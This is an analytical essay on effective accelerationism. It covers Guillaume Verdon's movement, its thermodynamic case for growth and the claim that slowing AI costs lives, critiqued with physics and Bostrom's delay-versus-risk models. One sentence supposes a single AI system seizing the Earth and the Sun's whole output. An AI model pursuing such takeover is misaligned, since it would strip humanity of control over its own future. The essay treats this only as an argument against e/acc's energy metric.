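# Effective accelerationism and the claim that slowing AI harms humanity

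## The movement, its founders and its quarrel with "decels"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (supporters pronounce it "ee-ack"), is a movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. It began in 2022 among a few pseudonymous accounts on Twitter, now X. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos". He and his associates argue from thermodynamics that growth in intelligence and energy use is good. They also believe that trying to slow AI is a moral wrong against humanity because it forfeits cures and abundance. E/acc has no formal organisation. Anyone can join by adding the label to a profile, and anyone who dislikes part of the doctrine can start a variant.

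### The founding texts

Four authors using the handles BasedBeffJezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle first announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a newsletter in May 2022. Jezos introduced it on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". *Tech Strikes Back*, a largely sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis, reports that he has admitted the announcement was something of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. Many readers asked what e/acc was. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

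A fuller statement followed on 10 July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they say they put together quickly after public and private conversations. They start with physics and reason from a hypothesis about the origin of life to the conclusion that civilisation ought to capture more energy. They then turn to politics, arguing that markets full of competing experiments find useful technologies better than central control does, and that heavy regulation suppresses the diversity of firms and ideas, which they call variance. The movement quarrelled with advocates of caution from the start, and near the end of the list the two reply to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

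Another early post put the aims in more practical terms. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman read out its four goals: harness more energy, which in the short term almost certainly means nuclear fission; promote population and economic growth; create AGI; and develop transport between planets and stars.

The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. In a 2026 interview on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Verdon said that when he arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area, worry about AI was the only ideology available and every AI laboratory shared it. He said he wanted to create an opposing one.

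### What e/acc took from Nick Land

The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, which owes most to the British philosopher Nick Land. Land described capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society, and he wanted to intensify it rather than restrain it. He expected the human species to disintegrate as machines improved. E/acc's founders kept his view of capitalism. In a footnote to the *Notes*, they credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence that steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow, and Verdon told Hsu that he is still "Landian" on this point. They also use the word "hyperstition", which came from Land's circle in the 1990s and means an idea that helps make itself true once people believe it.

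E/acc breaks with Land mostly over what the process is for. Land wrote about a force indifferent to human welfare. E/acc's founders promise longer lives and greater wealth, and they tell their readers to build companies because individuals can steer the future. They are closer to Land on the fate of humanity than their cheerful tone suggests. The *Notes* disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life, and in them Jezos counts himself among the "post-humanists", who expect intelligence to move into non-biological bodies in order to reach the stars. In his later interviews Verdon talks more about people augmenting themselves with AI, though he also expects purely synthetic minds to develop independently. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

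### Verdon, Google and Extropic

Verdon grew up in Montreal and trained as a theoretical physicist. He studied black holes before moving to quantum machine learning, which combines AI with quantum computing. At the University of Waterloo, he and several colleagues started TensorFlow Quantum, which became Google's software for writing quantum machine learning programs. He then worked at X, the Google parent company's laboratory for speculative projects. He grew tired of waiting for useful quantum computers and told Fridman that their timelines had begun to look like those for nuclear fusion. He quit, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and spent about 100,000 dollars on graphics processors.

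Verdon founded Extropic in 2022 with Trevor McCourt, a colleague from TensorFlow Quantum. Ordinary chips spend energy to keep random physical noise from disturbing their calculations. Extropic is trying to build chips that use this noise, so that physical processes in the device do some of the computation for machine learning. The company announced $14.1 million in early funding in December 2023. By 2026, Verdon was speaking of a 10,000-fold gain in "intelligence per watt".

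This gives him a financial interest in the argument. He told Hsu that AI built on today's processors would be limited by the supply of electricity and that "physics-based" computing would drive the next cycle, though he admitted he was biased. A halt to developing more capable AI would probably shrink the market he is counting on. His dislike of concentrated power also fits the business. He told Fridman that the chipmaker Nvidia's dominance was a point of failure, and offered his own approach to hardware as a remedy. The philosophy and the company also developed together, and Verdon recalls writing the manifesto during what he thought were his last two weeks of holiday before Extropic began. A financial interest doesn't refute an argument, and his opponents in the large AI companies have interests too, but it is a reason to check his forecasts against other people's.

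For a year and a half, few people knew that Jezos and Verdon were the same man. Forbes revealed it on 1 December 2023, after comparing Verdon's voice in recorded talks with Jezos's voice in live audio discussions on X. A media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match, and Forbes defended the disclosure as in the public interest. Verdon called it "doxxing". He told Fridman that reporters had contacted his investors, that his account had just reached 50,000 followers, and that people who wanted to silence him now knew where to apply pressure. The story forced him to confirm his identity and describe Extropic earlier than he had planned.

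### "Decels" and "doomers"

E/acc supporters use two hostile names for their opponents. A "decel", short for "decelerationist", is anyone who wants to slow AI or growth. A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Many people fit both labels, but "decel" is much broader. Supporters of degrowth, who want economies to produce and consume less to protect the environment, are decels whatever they think about AI. So are cautious employees of large technology companies, whom The New Atlantis identified as the nearest thing to a representative group of decels. Verdon has linked AI caution with the German campaigns that helped close nuclear power stations.

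Someone who wants more nuclear power and faster approval of medicines, and who would delay only the most powerful AI systems, agrees with e/acc on nearly everything except AI. Grouping that person with all the other "decels" hides this agreement and makes a narrow worry about one technology look like a general fear of the future.

Effective accelerationists often describe their opponents' views as a kind of illness. Verdon told Fridman that a lack of spiritual and cultural belonging had let "parasitic ideologies" spread from mind to mind. Elon Musk speaks of a "mind virus", and Verdon calls the pattern he thinks such ideologies share the "decel mind virus complex". When Hsu asked Verdon in 2026 what he says to a worried stranger at a party, he joked that he first asks whether the person has an anxiety disorder.

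The joke rests on an argument about hyperstition. Verdon reasons that people steer the world towards what they expect, so those who dwell on catastrophe make one more likely. History gives him some support. Fear of dangerous AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that have done most to advance AI, and Verdon credits the doomers with setting off the current boom. But that history shows only that worried people can speed up a technology, not whether the technology is dangerous. Someone who believes it is dangerous is unlikely to be reassured by advice to stop thinking about it.

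Verdon's more serious charge, which he made to Fridman, is that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He argued that because no level of control makes people completely safe, whoever is in charge can always ask for a little more, and that this could end in total surveillance. He said he was not claiming that the field was already corrupt, only that it could become so. By 2026 he was more willing to credit individuals with good intentions. When Hsu suggested that most doomers mean well, Verdon agreed about "most" of them but was suspicious of their bosses.

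The founders accept some work on AI safety. The New Atlantis quoted bayeslord insisting that e/acc values "reliability engineering" and does not object to people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Verdon told Fridman that he would argue for AI safety himself if nobody were working on it. They oppose policy based on fear and any rule that leaves a few companies and a government in control of AI.

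### The persona as a strategy

It is hard to tell how far Verdon means what he writes as Jezos, because he has described the character as a tool. In the 2023 interview, he said the account began as a release from the secrecy of his job at Google, where he could try out thoughts he would not have put under his own name. He said the movement that grew from it was meant to polarise the technology industry, so that its two camps would then have to talk and find an optimum together. He and his associates wrapped serious claims in jokes because, he said, it is difficult to argue with a cartoon frog. He acknowledged that the best balance between central and dispersed control lies somewhere in the middle.

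In 2026 he was more explicit about the method. He said in the Hsu interview that social media rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject drifted to two extremes. One extreme on AI already existed, so to create a rival camp he would have to take the opposite one, even if his own views lay somewhere between the two. He built an "instrumental character" to do this. A hundred short posts in a day reach more readers than one long, careful post. His aim was to keep governments from over-regulating AI, since he thought policy gets pulled towards wherever opinion gathers.

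Verdon says he exaggerated on purpose, though he may be making this sound more planned than it was, now that it seems to have worked. He also denied to Hsu that Jezos was mere role-play, and told Fridman that the two identities had begun to merge in his mind even before Forbes connected them. Still, his claim that he exaggerated gives readers reason to discount the posts. The *Notes* and the long interviews are a better guide to what he believes.

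### From profile labels to elections

Effective accelerationism attracted powerful supporters. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" in their X profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which makes many of the same arguments as the movement, including the claim that slowing AI leads to deaths. In December Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, warned an audience of defence officials against the movement by name and said that breaking things was too dangerous in AI.

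Policy then shifted in e/acc's favor. Verdon had complained to Fridman about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he feared would put openly available models under government control. Donald Trump won the 2024 election and revoked the order on his first day in office. Several technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. Fortune (2025) reported the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the network, which planned to support friendly politicians in both parties.

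Looking back on all this in the Hsu interview, Verdon said "we won", adding "at least for now". He said he was aligned with the Trump administration and its leaning towards deregulation. Three years earlier, he had told Fridman that e/acc was neither left nor right.

It is less clear how much e/acc contributed to the victory. Investors and AI companies had commercial reasons to resist regulation long before anyone coined the term, and Leading the Future is an industry campaign, though it shares a prominent backer with e/acc. The movement gave these investors and companies a vocabulary and some moral confidence. Verdon believes it changed the outcome, but he offers little evidence beyond the order of events.

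He also said that the pendulum might be swinging back, and the results of the November 2026 midterm elections supported his view. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Shakeel Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. He also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost their races.

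Super PACs on the industry's side were also outspent. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Kate Gage (2026) put their spending at 27.9 million dollars, against 44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the AI companies on populist grounds. All eleven candidates the populist groups tried to defeat lost.

These scores should be discounted somewhat, because in a Democratic landslide many Republicans would have lost whatever their donors thought about AI. Hashim himself held that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An exit poll that Gage cites suggests otherwise, since 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people can say that about an issue and still vote as they always would have. The local ballot measures are stronger evidence because voters were deciding a single question. Of 41 measures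 on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, 40 went against the industry. Voters with a data centre planned nearby may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than human extinction, but their opposition is much the same obstacle to a movement that wants more computing and energy as quickly as possible.

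## The argument from thermodynamics that growth is good

Thermodynamics is the branch of physics that deals with heat, energy and the direction in which things change. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it rises as free energy turns into waste heat. A living thing takes in free energy as food or sunlight and gives off heat, which physicists call dissipation. In the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord reason from these facts to a duty to speed up civilisation. Put in order, their argument runs:

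1. Driven matter, meaning matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy, tends towards forms that capture free energy and dissipate it. (Describes)
2. Life, intelligence and markets are such forms. (Describes)
3. This process produced everything people value. (Describes)
4. So people should speed the process up. (Prescribes)
5. Slowing it down is therefore wrong. (Prescribes)

Verdon gave Fridman a shorter version of the argument, which he called the core thesis. He said that thermodynamic adaptation brought humanity this far, and that "that process is good and we should keep it going". Similar reasoning appears in academic writing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes the growth of complex systems as one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and rejects any halt to it for that reason.

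### What the physics allows

The physics begins with a puzzle about films run backwards. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about e/acc's use of this science, explains it with billiards. On a table without friction, a film of a shot looks just as plausible in reverse. On a real table the balls slow down and warm the cloth, and the shot could run backwards only if countless atoms in the cloth happened to push the balls at the right moment. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks made this exact:

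P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular microscopic path from its starting point. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces the path if every particle's velocity flips and any outside force runs backwards. Q is the heat released into the surroundings on the forward path, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy, and e is about 2.718. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. At room temperature, ten times kT is a tiny amount of heat. A billiard shot releases far more, so we never see one undo itself.

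England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used the same principle to work out what it costs a living thing to copy itself. Jeremy England, then a physicist at MIT, considered conditions that an observer could recognise, such as "one bacterium in the dish" (call it A) and "two bacteria in the dish" (B). He derived an inequality, which can be written as:

Q/kT ≥ ln(1/R) − ΔS

Here Q is the average heat released as the system goes from A to B. R is the probability that the system, once in B, returns to A in the same length of time, and ln is the natural logarithm, so ln(1/R) gets larger as a return becomes less likely. ΔS is the change in the system's entropy, measured in units of k. The harder a change is to undo, the more heat it must release. *Origins of Life* (2017) points out that one cell often becomes two, but nobody sees two daughter cells merge back into one.

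The inequality sets a minimum on dissipation, but it does not mean that nature favours whatever dissipates most. England estimated the minimum for the bacterium *E. coli* from its division time of 20 minutes and the roughly 600 years that a bond in its proteins takes to break on its own. The bacterium actually gives off less than three times the minimum, and England found it remarkable that an organism could copy itself with so little waste.

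He also showed how the minimum can rule a process out. A certain RNA molecule that copies itself must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and its chemical reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it through the same reaction would have to release at least 16. The reaction can't supply that much, so the higher heat requirement prevents the DNA version rather than making it more likely.

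E/acc's stronger claim, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, comes from a later paper, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), which compares the odds of two outcomes for a driven system. It finds that the odds depend on four things: how many microscopic arrangements each outcome covers, how easily the system can get there and back, how much heat it dissipates on average on the way, and how much that heat varies from one path to another. If the other three are equal, the outcome that dissipates more heat is exponentially more likely. The *Notes* omit this condition, and in practice the other three are rarely equal. For example, a log surrounded by oxygen could release a lot of heat by burning, but it doesn't catch fire at room temperature because the reaction has to overcome an energy barrier first.

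### How far physicists accept it

England uses the term "dissipative adaptation" for the hypothesis that driven matter can come to seem adapted to its surroundings by absorbing and dissipating energy. The hypothesis is respectable physics, but it applies more narrowly than e/acc proponents suggest. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's basic relation in a different way and judged that it rests on "serious physical ideas". *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes a simple quantum model in which the most stable state was the one that had absorbed the most work and then released it as heat.

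*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some think England's generalised second law is unnecessary because the traditional accounting of entropy already covers open systems. The most damaging criticism for e/acc is from Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. In a later form of England's inequality, the entropy produced in making one copy must be at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which each one falls apart into its original ingredients. Many readers took this for a universal law linking heat to growth. Kolchinsky proved that no replicator can both multiply and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per head without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. A real organism decays into different waste products through a separate process, so no general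 law ties the two rates to the heat. The proof rules out the version of England's result that sounds most like a law of life, but Kolchinsky stresses that the underlying physics still holds.

In a 2015 article that a reader quotes beneath *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England himself warned that dissipation does not necessarily keep increasing over time and that the most likely result of driving a system is sometimes "a pile of broken shards".

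The essay accepts England's derivation but questions what it can predict. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. One commenter replied that a tree dissipates energy better, and the essay's author answered that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy in total, and nothing lives there. To find out whether a planet will produce life, a scientist would have to study its chemistry in detail, as scientists already did before England's work.

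The argument is weaker at the scale of the universe, where e/acc most needs it. England's result applies to a system with an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source. If the aim were to produce entropy, black holes would also be far more effective than life. Dropping nutrients into a black hole creates far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria. The author estimates that if an enormous civilisation stopped two black holes from merging, it would prevent more entropy than its own energy use could produce in many times the present age of the universe.

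Verdon could reply that he doesn't value entropy as such. The *Notes* describe the physics as turning free energy into entropy, but the goal as turning it into "utility". Utility is a more attractive goal, but it is a different quantity, and England's equations contain no term for it. The physical premise is true of some driven systems but unproven for life in general, and it doesn't support the idea that the universe favours ever greater civilisations.

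### Energy as a measure of good

Verdon's preferred measure of progress is the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A common version of it is:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

A civilisation's rating on the Kardashev scale is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is the power it uses in watts, so each increase of 0.1 in K means ten times the power. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives a K of about 0.73. A Type I civilisation, with K equal to 1, would use 10^16 watts, or 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, getting there would take a little over three centuries. Type II corresponds to 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's whole output, and Type III to 10^36, on the scale of a galaxy.

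In the 2026 interview with Hsu, Verdon explained why he prefers this to pleasure minus suffering, the measure he associates with effective altruism. He said suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. He regards pain as a "biased and noisy" signal that something threatens an organism's survival, and pleasure as the opposite signal, so he would rather measure survival directly. He also thinks people who maximise pleasure will end up with slot machines, endless scrolling and "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. He had told Fridman that energy is a quantity "that cannot be gamed".

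Wireheading is a real problem for anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good, and many philosophers reject that view partly because of it. The rest of Verdon's case is weak. A quantity can be objective without being valuable, like the total weight of a country's buildings. Even if pain evolved to warn of danger, it still matters to the person who feels it when the warning is false. On Verdon's account, chronic pain that never shortened anyone's life would not count as bad. He doesn't seem to believe this himself, because in the same interview he urged people not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future.

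Energy use is also easy to inflate, since a government could raise K by heating empty warehouses. Verdon's company is trying to get more computation from each watt, which would lower K if demand for computing stayed fixed. He told Hsu that the "ultimate good" is the intelligence of civilisation, which he calculates by multiplying its power use by its intelligence per watt. In the same conversation he said he wanted civilisation to hold together for as long as possible. Energy, intelligence and survival often rise together, but when they conflict he needs a reason from outside the equations to put one first.

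### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were as e/acc describes it, the argument would still have to get from what matter tends to do to what people should do. In the eighteenth century David Hume pointed out that no list of facts yields an "ought" without a premise about value. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to the mistake of defining goodness as some natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. Moore's test applies here because someone can know for certain that one future captures more energy than another and still sensibly ask whether it is better.

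A reader illustrated the point in a comment under the *Notes*. A woman with cancer visits a doctor who could treat her. The doctor refuses, saying it is the "will of the universe" that the disease consume her and return her nutrients to the soil, and then lectures her on the chemistry of decay. Even if the lecture is accurate, it gives no reason to withhold treatment.

A defender of e/acc might say that this doctor has misunderstood the physics, since a living patient uses more free energy than a dead one. But a tumour also captures energy and copies itself very effectively. To side with the patient over the tumour, the defender needs a standard for which kinds of growth are good, and thermodynamics doesn't provide one.

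Verdon's appeal to origins has the same weakness. He told Fridman that people have "a responsibility" to extend life beyond the Earth "because that's the process that brought us here". That process also led to smallpox and, for most of history, to the deaths of about half of all children before they grew up, and nobody thinks doctors were wrong to interfere.

It is also unclear why an inevitable process should need a movement. Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, and he told Fridman that a person can disbelieve in gravity but can't opt out of it. But gravity works without anyone campaigning for it. "Decels" can do harm only if they can slow progress, in which case it is not inevitable in the way that falling is.

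Verdon replies that the law is statistical, so civilisation is not on "stiff rails", and particular groups can refuse to grow and get left behind. This is consistent, but it changes the accusation. Those who slow down would be making a bad bet rather than defying a law of physics, and they would mainly be harming themselves and the people who depend on them.

### "Accelerate or die"

E/acc's best reply is that the world keeps changing, and anything that stays the same becomes less suited to it and eventually dies out. Verdon put this to Fridman as "grow or die" and to Hsu as "accelerate or die". He gave Hsu the example of two Earths, one that keeps advancing and one that clamps down on technology. When an asteroid comes, only the first can deflect it.

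This supplies a missing premise, that the survival of civilisation is good. Nearly everyone accepts that, including most of the people e/acc calls doomers. If survival is good and requires acceleration, people have a strong reason to accelerate. But growth is then good because it helps civilisation survive, not because of thermodynamics. The conclusion depends on whether faster growth, and faster AI in particular, makes survival more likely. Doomers think it makes survival less likely, and Crooks's and England's work can't settle that disagreement.

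The claim that survival requires acceleration is also too strong. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* makes the weaker claim that systems which "cease to adapt" get erased. A system can adapt without growing as fast as possible, or without growing at all. Horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions of years with much the same body. A society that slowed one technology could keep changing in every other way. Asteroids large enough to end civilisation are so rare that a delay of ten or twenty years would barely affect the odds of meeting one unprepared.

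Verdon partly concedes that speed has its own dangers. He told Hsu that a species which stays static loses fitness, but one that changes very quickly loses its connection with what it originally was. So a species could accelerate and still die, if "die" means that nothing recognisably human is left. Whether that would be a loss depends on what is supposed to survive, and e/acc has no "particular allegiance" to biological life. If capturing energy is what counts, then people matter because they currently capture it, and machines that captured more would be an improvement even if no humans remained. Verdon expects humans and machines to coexist and says he wants them to, but his measure of good gives him no reason to mind if they don't.

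The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the posthuman goal because a future in which machines or radically altered descendants replace us would be a form of human extinction, however far intelligence spreads. Torres says many of e/acc's opponents in effective altruism share this goal, and sees their dispute with e/acc as a disagreement between closely related groups. Not everyone will agree that gradual, voluntary change amounts to extinction, but the objection is much harder to answer if the replacement is abrupt and most people never chose it.

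The *Notes* say there is no need to worry that such successors will be "zombie" intelligence, meaning minds with no conscious experience, because conscious minds will have a thermodynamic advantage. They give no evidence for this, and none of the four quantities in the 2014 paper measures consciousness. If the claim is wrong, the process could fill the galaxy with machines for which nothing is good or bad.

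The physics also doesn't guarantee variety. In July 2026 roon, who works at OpenAI and posts under that pseudonym, objected that physics allows one replicator to take nearly everything. If a single AI system seized the Earth and then captured the Sun's whole output, K would pass 2, which would be a triumph as measured by energy. Verdon regards a single all-powerful AI as one of the worst possible outcomes. To explain why, he has to appeal to liberty and the benefits of variance, because the number of watts would be the same whether one AI or many used them.

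## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

E/acc's other main argument, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that people who are dying now might live if better technology came sooner. Andreessen (2023) put it most starkly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them. Verdon talks about lost opportunity rather than guilt. In the Hsu interview, he said that nobody can estimate what humanity would give up by "killing AI in the womb", because AI produces other technologies and can improve both itself and people.

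Neither man sets out his reasoning in steps, but the accusation needs four premises:

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI postpones this.
3. Postponing a rescue is a harm like killing.
4. The dangers of going faster do not outweigh the lives saved.

### Which deaths AI could prevent

Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent run "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". The best evidence so far is for cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year. If driverless cars cut deaths everywhere by as much as Waymo's cars cut injury crashes,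 they would save about a million lives a year, which is less than 2 per cent of all deaths.

Most people die of disease and old age, so the claim depends mainly on medicine, where the evidence is thinner. Verdon told Hsu that everybody has a story about an AI solving a health problem that a doctor had no time for. Such stories may be true, but we can't use them to estimate how many deaths AI prevents. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is a better sign. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. Many drugs fail at this stage. According to the same announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

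### What a slowdown would postpone

Rentosertib's timetable suggests that trials, as well as AI, set the pace of medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) doubts that AI close to human level would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must pass long trials and then take more time to reach most of the world.

The claim can hold even if trials are slow. If a drug takes ten years to get from discovery to the pharmacy, discovering it a year later still means patients get it a year later. A slowdown in AI would do less harm if promising drugs were already waiting for funding and trial volunteers. In that case, faster trials would save more lives than a more capable model would.

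Whether slowing AI would lead to deaths also depends on which AI is slowed. Fortune (2023) answered Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Halting the development of more capable general-purpose models might not affect Waymo's cars or Insilico's drug searches.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, has a good reply. He expects general-purpose AI agents that can do whole jobs to improve health far more than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. In the same way, curing cancer or reversing ageing may need a richer and more productive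 economy as well as advances in biology. Barnett adds that these agents worry people for the same reason that they are useful, so if he is right, putting off all the danger would also put off some of the cures.

### Killing, blocking a rescue and failing to help

The word "murder" blurs some important differences. A factory owner who knowingly poisons a town's water kills people. Someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head blocks a rescue. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure only fails to help, and nobody would call her a murderer, even though the cure would have saved lives.

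Barnett, who gives the example of the surgeon, argues that a government that forces AI companies to stop is more like the gunman than the scientist. He is right that a ban uses force, but the surgeon endangers only a patient who presumably wants the operation. A closer comparison would be a lifeguard who can reach a drowning man only by driving a motorboat through a crowd of swimmers. Someone who stops the boat hasn't murdered the drowning man. Whether they were right to stop it depends on how likely the boat was to hit swimmers and how many it would have hit.

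Drug regulators regularly face this choice. When they require another year of trials for a drug that turns out to work, some patients die who would have lived. Critics often accuse regulators of weighing the risks badly, sometimes correctly, but that is different from accusing them of murder.

If holding back a life-saving AI is a form of murder, then recklessly releasing one that kills people is surely murder too. Andreessen's plainer claim, that delay leads to deaths, is easier to defend. Those deaths are as real as deaths from an accident, and anyone who wants to slow AI should count them.

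### How much safety a year must buy

The remaining premise is about numbers, and a simple sum helps to show which ones matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, and United Nations projections put the world's population at about 8.3 billion in 2026. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a share f of all deaths. A one-year delay then costs f × 62 million lives. If the delay also lowers the probability of human extinction by d, it saves d × 8.3 billion lives on average. The two are equal when:

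d = f × 62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075 × f

If AI would prevent every death (f = 1), a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths (f = 0.1), the break-even reduction is 0.075 points.

So someone who thinks a year of safety work would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9 should accept the delay, even if AI would end death. Someone who thinks the whole risk is only half a per cent should refuse the delay if AI would prevent every death, because even removing all of that risk would save fewer lives, on average, than the delay would lose.

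The sum counts lives rather than years of life. If AI brought only ordinary medical progress, many of the people it saved would be old and would gain a few years each, whereas extinction would take whole lifetimes from children. Counting years would therefore favour delay, as would giving any weight to people not yet born. On the other side, the sum omits the illness and poverty that AI could relieve without preventing a death, and the pandemics or wars it might help avert. It also omits disasters short of extinction, and it rests on the assumption that delay makes AI safer, which e/acc denies.

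### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

Bostrom, who introduced many people to the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, did a much larger version of this calculation in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people, so every moment of delay in reaching them wastes an enormous number of possible lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, although the argument sounds like a case for acceleration. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that a delay of more than ten million years would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, by one percentage point. This is a problem for Verdon, because the greater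 the rewards that he says nobody can estimate, the more humanity would lose by dying out before it gained them.

In 2026 Bostrom asked what follows if only people who already exist count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model is a choice between launching it now and never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. With x as the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average if:

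(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit is so high largely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The choice between now and never is also artificial, because people could wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model the best time to wait, in years, is:

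t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the answer is zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile for as long as another year removes more risk than the share of people who would die during it. These are some of Bostrom's results:

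| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Short waits look more harmful in this model than they really are. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die every year. The true figure today is about 0.75 per cent, because most deaths come late in life. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 per cent in the same formula raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but eight months is much too short. Bostrom's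 own variations change the result less. When he assumes that people care 3 per cent less about each later year, the best wait in this case rises to 2.6 years.

His fuller models separate the time before such AI exists from a pause between building it and putting it into full use. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly and use it in their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about a year before it slows. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another version adds safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best time to put the system into full use then depends on whether it keeps passing, rather than being fixed in advance.

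Only half of this advice supports e/acc. Bostrom also accepts that progress against ageing without superintelligence could make a long wait less deadly. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

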